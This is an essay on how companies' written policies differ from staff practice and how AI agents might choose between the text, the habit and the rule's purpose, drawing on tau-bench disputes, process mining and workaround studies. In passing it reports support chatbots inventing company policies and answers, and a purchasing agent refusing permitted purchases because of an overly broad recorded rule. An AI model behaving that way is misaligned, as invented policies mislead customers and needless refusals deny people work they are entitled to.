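Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* reports that the same agent also answered a question about a recent update with release notes from 2018. The company responded by deleting any article that nobody had used for a year. That removes a lot of old text, but it could also remove the only page about a rare problem. Without that page, an agent might invent an answer from whatever remained, as the agents did in the audit-log test.

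Other well-known failures have different causes. Olive, the agent of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, talked to customers about its mother. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) suggests that the remarks came from scripts that people had written years earlier for an older system. Woolworths had forgotten these scripts, but they weren't policies. Fisher (2025) reports in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* that the support chatbot of Cursor, a coding tool, told a customer about a company policy that did not exist. Updating the company's documents would not have removed this policy, because it was never in them.

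*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a system at Amazon Web Services designed to find gaps in a team's runbook, its instructions for dealing with faults. One agent read the runbook and posted advice on each new incident. After engineers resolved the incident, a second agent compared the advice with the recorded solution and suggested changes to the runbook. The team used the system on 232 incidents over 17 weeks. D'Antonio and Xie assumed that any difference between the advice and the solution revealed a gap in the documentation, but the agent could also have misread a correct page. They measured the runbook's length and wording and the time engineers took to resolve incidents. These measures don't show how often the instructions were out of date.

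The lack of a clear public case is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Companies seldom publish their internal mistakes, and this kind is easy to miss because the agent's actions comply with the policy. An auditor who compared the software company's agent with the support policy would find nothing wrong. The first sign of trouble might be a growing queue of silent tickets, and even the queue might not grow if the support team closed them by hand every Friday.

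## Which meaning a system should follow

If the support team closes silent tickets by hand every Friday, the team and its agent are using different meanings of "resolved", and the company has to choose between them. It could hold the team to the policy, let the agent use the three-day rule, or find out why the policy requires confirmation and adopt whichever rule serves that reason better. More generally, a system could follow the written definition, the way people actually work, or the purpose of the rule. The company can't use accuracy scores to make this choice, as the example of the thousand tickets showed.

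### Following the document

The argument for the document has three premises:

1. Somebody with the authority to set the rule approved the written version, and nobody approved the habit.
2. An outsider can compare a system's actions with a text, but not with a custom that only the team knows.
3. The rule may protect people who aren't there to object when staff take a shortcut.

On this view, a system should follow the document until somebody with authority changes it.

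The first premise depends on the approval covering the disputed case. The manager who approved "the customer confirms" may never have thought about customers who don't reply. Managers can also accept a habit without writing anything down. If the support manager has known about the three-day rule for years, staff may reasonably think she agrees with it. But relying on that is risky. One nurse in Debono and colleagues' study expected management to blame her under a policy that management itself had set aside.

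A text helps an auditor only if it settles the case. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, searched the policies in τ-bench, the simulated customer conversations that Choi and colleagues extended, for points on which a competent agent could defend more than one action. Cao found 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's, and two auditors could disagree about any of them. The premise is also an argument for writing down any rule. If the company added the three-day rule to its policy, an auditor could check tickets against it just as easily.

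The third premise is the most important, because people often can't see the shortcut that harms them. A patient doesn't know that the nurse scanned a barcode on the doorjamb. But a written rule can also harm the people it applies to, like the one that stops a customer from exchanging a broken chair for the same model. We have to know what a rule is for to tell whether it protects anyone, so the premise depends on the rule's purpose.

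### Following practice

People who favour practice usually point to what staff know. The forklift driver who kept a card in a back pocket knew about a rush order that the written rules didn't allow for, and a system that copied experienced drivers might pick up some of that knowledge. But a habit can spread without the knowledge that justified it. New support workers learn the three-day rule in their first week, before they have seen what happens to silent customers. Even experienced staff see only some of the consequences. They notice the shorter queue, but customers who give up and buy another product are unlikely to write in to say so.

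A further premise is that organisations depend on departures from their rules, because work stalls when people follow the rules strictly. Unions use this in a work-to-rule, a protest in which staff do only what the rules require. In 1972 British rail unions told their members to work to rule and to refuse to work overtime, Sundays or rest days, intending to bring the railway to a halt. A driver working to rule might, for example, take far too long to check that his engine was in order. In the Court of Appeal case about the protest, *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, Lord Denning observed that the railway ran efficiently and safely when staff read the same rules reasonably.

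The protest is weaker evidence against rule books than it seems, because the drivers didn't follow all the rules. They applied some too strictly but ignored one that required them to make every effort to prevent avoidable delay. Refusing overtime would also have disrupted the trains, whatever the rule book contained.

Recent protests in South Korea mix the two in the same way. Rail workers began a campaign on 26 November 2026 that combined strict observance of safety rules with a refusal to work overtime, according to The Korea Times' *Unionized rail workers launch work-to-rule campaign; service disruptions likely* (2026). In December 2025, Seoul subway staff gave passengers a full 30 seconds to get on and off and refused tasks outside their job descriptions. Financial News reported trains two to three minutes late at one station as the rush hour built up. The previous year's protest was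 much more disruptive, with 125 trains more than 20 minutes late on the first day and 27 on the second, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Working to rule can evidently cause anything from slight to serious delays. During a similar protest in 2022, a passenger said the longer stops made the train feel safer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seogyo Public Workers' Union Opposes Management's Workforce Reduction Plan*. If trains normally leave sooner, everyday practice may be faster partly because it gives up some safety.

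Practice is also arguably the real policy, because it is what the public encounters. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the routines and decisions of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people directly add up to the policy the public receives. These employees have too many cases, conflicting goals and considerable freedom in how they treat each person. They cope by developing routines, rationing their attention and sorting people into simple categories. At the Lakeside welfare office, an applicant with a joint bank account could lose old-age assistance because of how staff interpreted "possess", whatever the property limit was intended to mean.

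Lipsky's claim describes how public services work, and it doesn't follow that front-line staff *should* decide what a rule means. In *A Design Perspective on Policy Implementation* (1987), Stephen Linder and Guy Peters made this objection to researchers who study policy from the front line upwards. Lipsky also recognised that routines can make a workload manageable but leave clients worse off.

In *State Agent or Citizen Agent* (2000), Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno questioned whether front-line workers think of themselves as making policy. They reported that workers mostly told stories about responding to particular people and judging what each one deserved. If so, a caseworker who bends a rule for one applicant may not want the decision to set a precedent, but a model trained on the records will treat it as one.

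Computers can also take these decisions away from frontline staff. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this in 2002 in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. Once software handled most cases, the people who designed it had much of the discretion caseworkers used to have. An agent that copies practice would have a similar effect, because the developer who chooses the training records decides whose habits become policy and may never meet a client.

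### Following the purpose

The third answer is that people make rules for reasons, and a rule should apply only as far as its reasons do. The text and the practice are both evidence of those reasons, which people can usually work out well enough to decide a disputed case.

Denning reasoned similarly about the railway. He held that staff must read the rules reasonably, fit them together sensibly, and take account of "the way they have been applied in practice", which helped to show what the rules required. He also held that following a deliberately obstructive reading was a breach of contract.

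Some rules exist to stop people from arguing about reasons. A shop sets a 30-day limit on returns so that its staff don't have to discuss whether day 31 is close enough. If a system reconsiders the purpose of the limit for every customer, the shop loses that benefit.

The evidence can also mislead. The three-day rule may show what the company wants, or only that staff dislike long queues. A policy may be a compromise between managers who wanted different things, and so have no single purpose.

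Whoever states the purpose also gains power over everyone else. Lord Justice Buckley, another judge in the railway case, relied on the employer's commercial objective, which the rail unions were deliberately trying to frustrate. Thompsons, a law firm on the union side, complained in *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited* (2002) that Denning's judgment had "hamstrung" unions, which had to meet demanding rules on ballots and notice even for protests that wouldn't normally break a contract. Buckley didn't think, however, that an employer could require "an unsafe system of work".

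If an agent follows a policy's purpose, a language model has to decide what that purpose is. The airline in τ-bench doesn't let customers change basic economy flights, but it lets them upgrade to another cabin. In one task that Cao examined, GPT-5 told the customer to upgrade first and then change the flights, while Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the restriction as still applying after an upgrade. The airline could have intended either. Purpose is therefore a better guide for people writing and revising a policy, who can consult each other and record their decision, than for an agent in the middle of a conversation.

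### The τ-bench disagreement

Two τ-bench clauses show that the choice of meaning can change what an agent should do. The airline's policy lets an agent compensate for a delay with a certificate worth $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". One expected answer nevertheless gave $150 to a customer who didn't want to change or cancel. The shop's policy allows exchanges only for a different version of the product, but one expected answer exchanged an item for an identical one.

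In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) treated both answers as errors. They removed the certificate, changed the replacement item to a different version, and released the corrected tasks as τ-bench Verified. Choi and colleagues kept answers that contradicted the same two clauses and treated the written policy as faulty instead.

GPT-5 scored 45.3 per cent on the original airline tasks and 78.9 per cent on the corrected ones. Siding with the policy accounts for only some of that rise. Cuadron and colleagues also fixed other mistakes and clarified the customers' instructions, which had lacked detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks.

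Others avoided taking a side. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, on a Princeton University website, drops the flawed tasks and keeps 26 of the 50. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine other benchmarks and replaced an expected answer only if the policy and facts shown to the model determined a new one. Otherwise they left the answer unresolved or excluded the case. That rule is sensible for a benchmark, but a company still has to handle a customer's case when its policy is unclear.

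How the disputed answer came about could decide between the two treatments. In a tax benchmark that Xiao and Cai examined, taxpayers must enter zero on the form if a subtraction gives zero or less. The program that produced the expected answers left out this step, so one taxpayer who owed $703 appeared to be due a refund of $387. Correcting it changed 27 of the 300 expected answers. Another program in the same benchmark applied the step properly, so the discrepancy was plainly a bug, not evidence of an unwritten tax rule. If whoever wrote the $150 answer overlooked the condition about changing or cancelling, Cuadron and colleagues were right to remove the certificate. If the writer considered the condition and thought the airline wouldn't insist on it, the answer is some evidence for the other view.

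A ruling from the policy's owner could also settle the matter, and τ-bench has something close to one. Cao compared an earlier version of the tasks with one from March 2026 and found that Sierra, which maintains them, had removed the certificate from both affected tasks. This supports Cuadron and colleagues on that clause. Cao thinks the original writer and the maintainers disagreed because the wording is ambiguous, though the writer may have made a mistake. Sierra did not change the policy, so the same dispute could arise in another task about a delayed flight. Cao suggests adding a sentence that makes the condition explicit.

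The wording had already led GPT-5 to fail. In one attempt, it concluded that the customer had to change flights to qualify, so it changed them and sent the expected $150. It scored zero because the expected answer left the flights unchanged.

The airline is invented, so it has no managers to consult and no real passengers who lost money. Its "real requirement" is whatever the people in charge of the benchmark decide. Choi and colleagues could therefore stipulate a requirement and validly test whether an agent learned it, but their experiment can't show that the airline's written rule was a mistake.

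At a real airline, someone could describe the delayed customer to the manager responsible for compensation, without mentioning the policy or what staff do, and ask what should happen. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) created a similar situation by having AI developers build customer service agents when a simulated client held some of the requirements. Agents built by developers that never questioned the client scored 0.16 on average, compared with 0.50 for agents whose developers asked at least four questions. More careful developers may also ask more questions, so asking may not explain the whole difference. But one developer searched the files three times for a memo about a funding limit and then gave up, when a single question would have produced the figure.

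The purpose of the shop's clause is also easier to infer than the purpose of the airline's. The shop probably requires a different version because customers rarely have a reason to swap an item for an identical one, but a customer with a broken chair does. The airline may offer the certificate to apologise for any delay, or only to compensate people who have to rearrange their trip. A researcher who always follows the text, or always follows the expected answers, could easily get one of these clauses wrong.

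### Three hard cases

The three answers also give different results for a safety check that staff skip, a refund they grant by custom, and a legal term they have narrowed.

| Case | Follow the document | Follow practice | Follow the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses give drugs without scanning the patient's wristband | Require the scan | Allow the dose without it | Require the scan, or another check that catches the same errors |
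| Shop staff accept a coat that a customer wore for ten minutes | Refuse the refund | Give the refund | Give it if the shop can sell the coat as new |
| Police count a report as a crime only after checking it | Record it under the national rules | Wait until an officer believes it | Record it, since the figures should include crimes that people report |

When a nurse skips the scan, she saves time and the patient bears the risk. Her experience is a poor guide to the size of that risk. Suppose each skipped scan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting a harmful error through. A nurse who skips 2,000 scans then has about an 82 per cent chance of never letting one through, and may conclude that the scan is unnecessary. She also has no authority to accept the risk on the patient's behalf. A system should therefore require the scan, even if the whole ward skips it.

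A patient in pain still shouldn't have to wait while someone looks for a working scanner. The hospital needs an authorised alternative, such as a second nurse reading the wristband aloud, and the system should record which check took place. If the check no longer prevents anything, someone responsible for patient safety can abolish it.

The coat is different because the shop bears the cost, and a manager may give away the shop's money. If she knows about the custom and approves, an agent that refuses the refund is enforcing a rule she doesn't want enforced. She should still decide whether the agent may follow the custom before it does so, since a custom can become much more expensive when software applies it. At a loss of £60 per coat, the shop loses £300 a week if staff accept five worn coats, but £6,000 if an agent accepts a hundred.

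The custom may also be unfair to customers who don't know to ask, or whom the assistant doesn't like. Putting the exception in the policy would let the agent offer it to everyone on the same terms. It would also force the shop to say how much wear is too much, which staff have so far decided for each coat.

In the police case, neither the team nor its managers had the authority to narrow the definition. An assistant chief constable told staff to investigate certain reports before recording them, but even an officer that senior could not change national rules. Much of the harm fell on victims and on people who relied on the figures. A system that records crimes should follow the national rules even if every officer in the force uses the narrower meaning and every past record reflects it. If the force thinks the rules are wrong, it can ask the Home Office to change them.

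Legal terms can be vague, and a team may have narrowed one on a lawyer's advice. If so, the developer should ask to see the advice and check that it covers the cases the system will handle. A practice that staff only believe to be lawful deserves much less weight.

The police example also shows why one system may need both meanings. The system should use the official definition to decide whether to record tonight's call. But it needs the officers' working meaning to interpret the force's figures from a year when they recorded only the reports they believed. Otherwise it will mistake a change in recording for a change in crime.

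The support manager probably has the authority to adopt the three-day rule for silent tickets, though any harm would fall mostly on customers who have given up. She could reduce that harm by having the agent warn customers before closing a ticket and reopen it if they reply later. Until she decides, the agent should leave the status alone and refer the question to her, as Devanathan and colleagues expected of agents whose documents lacked an answer. The agent needs to ask her about the rule only once, and it could stop sending reminders in the meantime.

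## How working meanings can be found and recorded

The support manager can decide whether to adopt the three-day rule only if she knows about it. Her staff may not think to mention it, and a developer who has read only the policy won't know to ask. Before building an agent, the company could look for such habits by watching people work, searching its event logs, having staff classify real cases, or using a language model to gather what employees know.

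### Watching people work

An observer who sat with the support team for a week would notice the three-day rule and the phone calls that are never recorded in the ticket. *Putting the SWORD to the test* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some nurses phone the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription has arrived instead of checking the computer. Neither the call nor a check on the computer leaves a record, so no analysis of the hospital's data could reveal this habit.

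Observation is slow, though. Earlier studies that used interviews and observation to examine workarounds took 20 to 30 hours of experts' time for a single case. People may also behave differently when someone is watching.

Watching people fill in a form can show how a field acquires a new meaning. Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025), in *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, asked 15 people to enter exam grades, new employees' details and conference registrations into three simple programs that logged every keystroke. The participants didn't know the study was about workarounds. Each received 45 records that didn't fit the forms, such as a grade of 105 where the maximum was normally 100.

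Participants gave up on only 22 of these 675 records. Most often they changed the data to fit the form or used part of the form in a way its designers hadn't intended. Some marked a record as suspicious in the box meant for feedback to students. When they combined two methods, they most often changed the data and explained the change in a comment box, so comments are a good place to look for local meanings. The participants worked alone, so the study shows how individuals improvise but not how a team settles on one meaning.

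### Comparing the log with the procedure

Most business software keeps an event log, a list of what happened in each case and when. In conformance checking, a program compares each case in the log with the steps that a procedure prescribes and reports where they differ. Suppose the software company's procedure has five steps:

1. The customer opens a ticket.
2. A worker accepts it.
3. The worker sends a fix.
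4. The customer confirms that the fix worked.
5. The worker sets the status to "Resolved".

For a silent ticket, the log contains steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. The program lines up the two sequences with as few mismatches as possible and finds one mismatch, the missing confirmation in step 4.

The main output is "fitness", which *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) describes as how well the prescribed process fits the log. One common formula divides the number of mismatches by the number there would be if no steps matched, then subtracts the result from 1. A silent ticket has one mismatch out of a possible nine, five for the prescribed steps and four for the logged ones. Its fitness is therefore 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, while a confirmed ticket scores 1.

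If 500 resolved tickets have a confirmation and 300 don't, their average fitness is about 0.96. That score looks excellent, even though staff skipped confirmation, the decisive step, on three of every eight tickets. A developer looking for working meanings should therefore read the list of mismatches as well as the score.

*A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) recommends ruling out other explanations before treating a mismatch as a fault in the work. If the customer confirmed by phone and nobody noted it, the log is wrong. If the company has dropped the confirmation rule but the program still compares tickets with the old procedure, the prescribed process is wrong. If the customer has gone out of business, closing the ticket may be a justified exception.

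The analyst then groups the remaining cases and asks whether together they help or harm the business. The three-day rule would show up at this stage as the same missing step on hundreds of tickets. Grohs and colleagues left good intentions out of their criteria because staff may not see all the consequences of what they do.

Conformance checking can't find a working meaning that leaves the steps unchanged. If the software required a tick beside "customer confirmed" and staff ticked it after three days without a reply, every ticket would still have perfect fitness. The shop's refunds for worn coats would also pass the check.

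### Searching for unusual cases

An analyst can also search an event log for workarounds without a written procedure to compare it with. Van der Waal and colleagues' SWORD method uses 22 patterns that may indicate a workaround, such as a long delay between taking a measurement and logging it. Thirteen of them require no prior knowledge of the process. For most patterns, a program ranks cases by how many standard deviations they are from the average, and an expert then looks at the most unusual ones.

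van der Waal and colleagues tried this on a week of data from University Medical Center Utrecht, covering 341 visits to the emergency department and 31 stays on a nursing ward. They had enough data to use nine of the patterns. In an interview of about an hour and a half, one doctor from each department explained the unusual cases, and together they identified 11 types of workaround.

Some emergency visits had no entry showing that a nurse had seen the patient. One explanation was that staff found it difficult to register new patients at weekends except in the emergency department, so they recorded patients going straight to a ward as emergency visits to get them a patient number. Anyone counting emergency visits would have included people who had never been to the department.

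Other visits seemed to last more than three days because the software wouldn't let staff discharge a patient until they had logged certain checks, which they didn't always have time to do. They sent the patient home anyway and moved the name to a part of the screen for patients elsewhere in the hospital, with the label "Administrative". A name listed there with that label meant that the patient had gone home but the paperwork wasn't finished.

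SWORD's rankings are less suited to finding habits that everyone shares. If the support team closes every silent ticket after three days, those tickets will look ordinary. A graph of when staff make entries can reveal some common habits, and in Utrecht it showed a peak in orders just before a change of shift. The researchers also expect nurses would have recognised workarounds that the two doctors missed.

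Working with two industrial companies, Lohr, Bartelheimer and colleagues (2024) extended the method in *Forging the LongSWORD*. They added two patterns that work across cases and a way to assess how a workaround affects people who don't use it.

### Labelling the same cases twice

Event logs can show that staff skip confirmations, but not how often the team would give a ticket a different status from the one the policy requires. The company can measure this by double labelling, in which people classify the same tickets once by the written definition and once by habit.

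Different people should do the two jobs, because someone who has just studied the policy will find it hard to ignore. Two employees from another department could read the policy and apply it to a random sample of tickets with the status hidden. Two members of the support team could see the same tickets in their usual software and answer "What would you set this to?"

Suppose two policy readers and two support team members label the same 200 tickets, and each pair settles its own disagreements before the company compares the results. The two pairs' final labels differ on 60 tickets, or 30 per cent. Given the sample size, the figure for all tickets is probably between about 24 and 37 per cent. Before settling their differences, the two policy readers disagreed on only eight tickets and the two team members on ten, so carelessness and vague wording can't explain most of the gap.

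The direction of the disagreements can also help show whether they are random. If the team chose "Resolved" on 58 of the 60 disputed tickets and the policy readers chose it on only two, random slips are an unlikely explanation. If nearly all 58 involve a silent customer, the company has identified the working meaning and measured its effect.

The company should also compare both sets of labels with the status that staff originally recorded. If the recorded status matches the team's answers on 195 tickets, the records reflect the team's habit. If it often matches neither set, many entries may be mistakes, or the team may label tickets differently at work than in the exercise.

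A random sample works badly when the disputed cases are rare. If only one ticket in 100 has no customer reply, a sample of 200 will contain about two. The company could instead use the event log to find tickets without a customer reply, label 100 of those and 100 others, and weight the results by how common each kind is. Even then, both pairs will miss any confirmation by phone that nobody noted in the file.

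### Learning from past queries

Double labelling takes too much work to use on every term in a large company. LinkedIn has millions of database tables, and "click-through rate" means different things to its notifications and search teams. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that writes database queries for LinkedIn's staff.

The chatbot uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked information about tables, columns and the people who use them. LinkedIn built the graph from documentation, code, wikis, past queries and notes that staff added. A program also groups tables by who used them over three months. The chatbot normally starts with tables that the person asking or their team uses, so it can give two teams different answers even if nobody has written down both definitions.

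LinkedIn's experts judged 53 per cent of 124 answers correct or nearly correct. To find out which information helped, the researchers removed one source after another and had GPT-4o grade the answers. When the system had only the structure of the tables, 9 per cent of answers were correct or nearly correct, compared with 48 per cent for the full system. Example queries written by staff helped most, raising the share from 24 to 49 per cent.

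Queries show how analysts apply a definition. If the software company's product analysts always exclude background checks when they count active users, their queries will contain that exclusion even if no document mentions it. A query can also contain an analyst's mistake, so LinkedIn filters its examples for quality and lets users certify good ones.

Adding staff notes and explanations of jargon lowered the share of good answers from 49 to 42 per cent, perhaps because some of the notes were irrelevant. The difference is about nine of the 133 test questions, and the researchers ran each version only once, so it could be due to chance. *Knowledge Activation* cites a similar finding for coding agents, which completed fewer tasks when developers gave them simple files of background information.

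In the experts' review, 24 per cent of the chatbot's answers had the wrong filter, the part of a query that selects which rows to include. Only 4 per cent combined tables incorrectly. Local definitions often appear in filters, such as `status = 'active'`, but a filter can also be wrong for simpler reasons, such as an incorrect date. The chatbot used models from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

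### Asking employees

Past queries rarely show why a team counts something as it does. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that asks employees about a data table. It starts with the table's name, its columns and the company's organisation chart. After each reply, it updates and scores its description of the table, then decides whether to ask another question or try someone else. If an employee names a colleague who may know more, the agent asks that colleague next.

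The agent's reported success rate of 94.9 per cent comes entirely from simulations, in which one language model played every employee and another invented the contents of each table. The researchers ran 864 simulations with companies of 20 to 200 people, and the agent succeeded in 820. A simulation counted as a success if the agent's final description mentioned every column, even if it explained some of them wrongly.

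Other scores are more informative about quality. A language model gave the descriptions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original, but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent rated its own work 7.43 out of 10, and this rating fell to 6.75 when it could see the correct description.

The simulations suggest that an agent can piece together scattered information. In the companies of 200 people, it reached the one employee who knew everything about the table in only 14 per cent of runs. But each column had a single correct description, which an employee either knew or didn't. No simulated team used a column in a way that contradicted its documentation, so the test can't show whether the agent would discover a working meaning. The researchers have begun trying the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and say that documentation has improved, but they give no figures.

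### Storing what the company learns

Once a company has found a rule, its agents need a reliable way to look it up. Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose an "organisational memory" shared by all of a company's agents. Each entry contains one rule, its source, when it applies, what to do and why. A program checks new entries for duplicates and conflicts, and a person with the relevant expertise approves, changes or rejects them.

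They tested the idea with nine invented documents and ten purchase requests. An agent handled each request four times. With the memory, the agent made the right decision 88 per cent of the time using GPT-4.1 and 95 per cent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ordinary document retrieval, the figures were 70 and 80 per cent. In one request, an employee ordered notebooks without naming a cost centre, the department that would pay. Document retrieval missed the rule that every purchase needs a cost centre, because the rule was in a finance policy that didn't mention notebooks.

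Most of the memory's remaining errors were refusals of permitted purchases. The researchers traced these to a rule that the program had recorded too broadly, an error that a human reviewer might catch. The design can also turn repeated staff corrections into proposed rules, but the test used only official documents, so it doesn't show how well the memory would handle a staff habit that contradicts them.

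*Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, by IBM researchers (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026), addresses the details that a short procedure leaves out. In one example, expenses over $250 need a manager's approval, but the procedure doesn't make clear whether exactly $250 counts. A developer settles this when correcting the agent's instructions. If the limit later rises to $300 and a model rewrites the instructions from the procedure, the developer has to settle it again.

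One system compares an agent's instructions before and after a developer's corrections and saves what the developer added. It proposes adding clarifications, exceptions and business rules to the official procedure, and a person can approve these additions. It keeps technical details in a separate file.

In the study, a language model judged whether instructions rebuilt from the procedure and the separate file would do the same job as the developer's version on eight workflows. It accepted 12 per cent as "functionally equivalent" with a simple prompt, 29 per cent when it also had the separate file, and 58 per cent when it had both the file and a report on how consistently details appeared across runs. The increase came from giving the judge more information and doesn't mean that agents did better work.

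When the researchers revised the procedures, the saved knowledge already covered 79.5 per cent of the new gaps. Once a clarification enters the official procedure, the system deletes it from the separate file, which avoids duplicates. But someone reading the procedure later may not realise that a rule began as a habit, or that older records follow a different rule.

### An entry that keeps both meanings

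The software company could keep this history by recording both meanings of "resolved" in one entry. Like PolicyBank's notes, the entry would show where a rule differs from the written policy, but it would also record who uses each meaning and for what.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Term | "Resolved" in the ticket table's status column |
| Official definition | The customer has confirmed that the fix worked |
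| Working meaning | The customer has confirmed, or has not replied within three days of receiving a fix |
| Who uses the working meaning | The whole support team; directors assume the official definition |
| Since when | March 2025 or earlier, based on the oldest silent ticket found |
| Evidence | Interviews with staff, the event log, and 200 tickets labelled twice, with 30 per cent disagreement |
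| For new silent tickets | Neither yet: leave the status alone until the support manager decides |
| For interpreting old tickets | Use the working meaning |
| For reports to directors | Use the official definition, and count silent tickets separately |
| For predicting whether a fault is fixed | Neither: check with a sample of customers |
| Owner and next check | Support manager, in six months |

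If a director asks how many customers confirmed their fixes in June, an agent with this entry can tell that counting "Resolved" rows would give the wrong answer. It can look for customers' replies instead and warn that the files may not include confirmations by phone. The company should attach the entry to the status column, because a search program can easily miss a definition on a separate page, as Wu and Xiao found with contracts.

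If the manager adopts the three-day rule, the company should add a dated line to the entry and keep the old line, which still describes earlier tickets. It could also create a second status, "Closed, no reply". Each new ticket would then show whether the customer had confirmed, and far fewer people would need to consult the entry.

### When the entry goes out of date

Once the three-day rule is in the policy, it becomes the official definition, and staff can depart from it too. A worker who sends a fix on Friday may count the weekend as two of the three days. Another may close tickets after two days when the queue is long, and colleagues may copy her. A year later the team could be following a two-day rule, and the entry would be as misleading as the old policy was.

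A program could detect this change by tracking how long staff wait between sending a fix and closing a ticket. It couldn't detect that staff had begun to accept "thanks, I'll try it tonight" as confirmation, because the sequence of steps would stay the same. To catch that, the company would have to repeat the double labelling occasionally, perhaps with a smaller sample. Nakayama and colleagues say that their own system cannot detect when saved knowledge is out of date.

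### The risk to staff

An event log that reveals the three-day rule will usually also show who closed each ticket, so staff have good reason to worry. If a company punishes them for what it finds, they may start to hide how they work.

*Digital Desire Paths* (Wiesche, Böhm and Schermann, 2024) describes this happening at a car manufacturer. Engineers often moved between computers and found repeated logins tedious, so they stayed logged in all day. The IT department then required them to insert their company identity card. Some engineers reported their cards lost, got replacements, and left the old cards in the machines. IT staff inspected the offices, confiscated the cards and summoned the engineers named on them. This deterred most engineers, but some broke their cards so that the piece in the slot was hard to see.

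The researchers had trouble finding out about such habits because people at the company were uncomfortable discussing workarounds on the record, but they told detailed stories once the audio recorder was off.

Doctors at a hospital in the same study broke the privacy policy by copying patient records onto USB drives to finish their paperwork at home. When the IT department disabled the USB ports, the doctors emailed the records to themselves. An IT employee could see from the system who had done this and described asking doctors, "was that you, copying files from your computer last Friday at 10:30pm?" The employee could have filed an official report but sympathised with the doctors and looked for a compromise.

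The doctors had begun using a field they called the "VIP flag" to mark especially sensitive records, and they agreed among themselves not to take those records home. The IT department accepted this working meaning, and Wiesche and colleagues found no further workarounds. They suggest that the hospital was more willing to compromise because its doctors had more independence than the car manufacturer's engineers. A comparison of two organisations is too small to show that tolerance generally works better than enforcement. The compromise left patients with some of the risk, since doctors could still take unflagged records home.

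The software company could reduce the risk to its staff by recording habits for the team as a whole and by removing names before anyone analyses the log, though removing names won't hide much in a team of four. The support manager could also promise not to discipline anyone for closing silent tickets, if she has the authority to keep that promise. A hospital can't reasonably promise to ignore everything it finds, because some habits endanger patients. It should tell staff before the interviews begin which kinds of habit it would have to act on, even though some staff will then say less.
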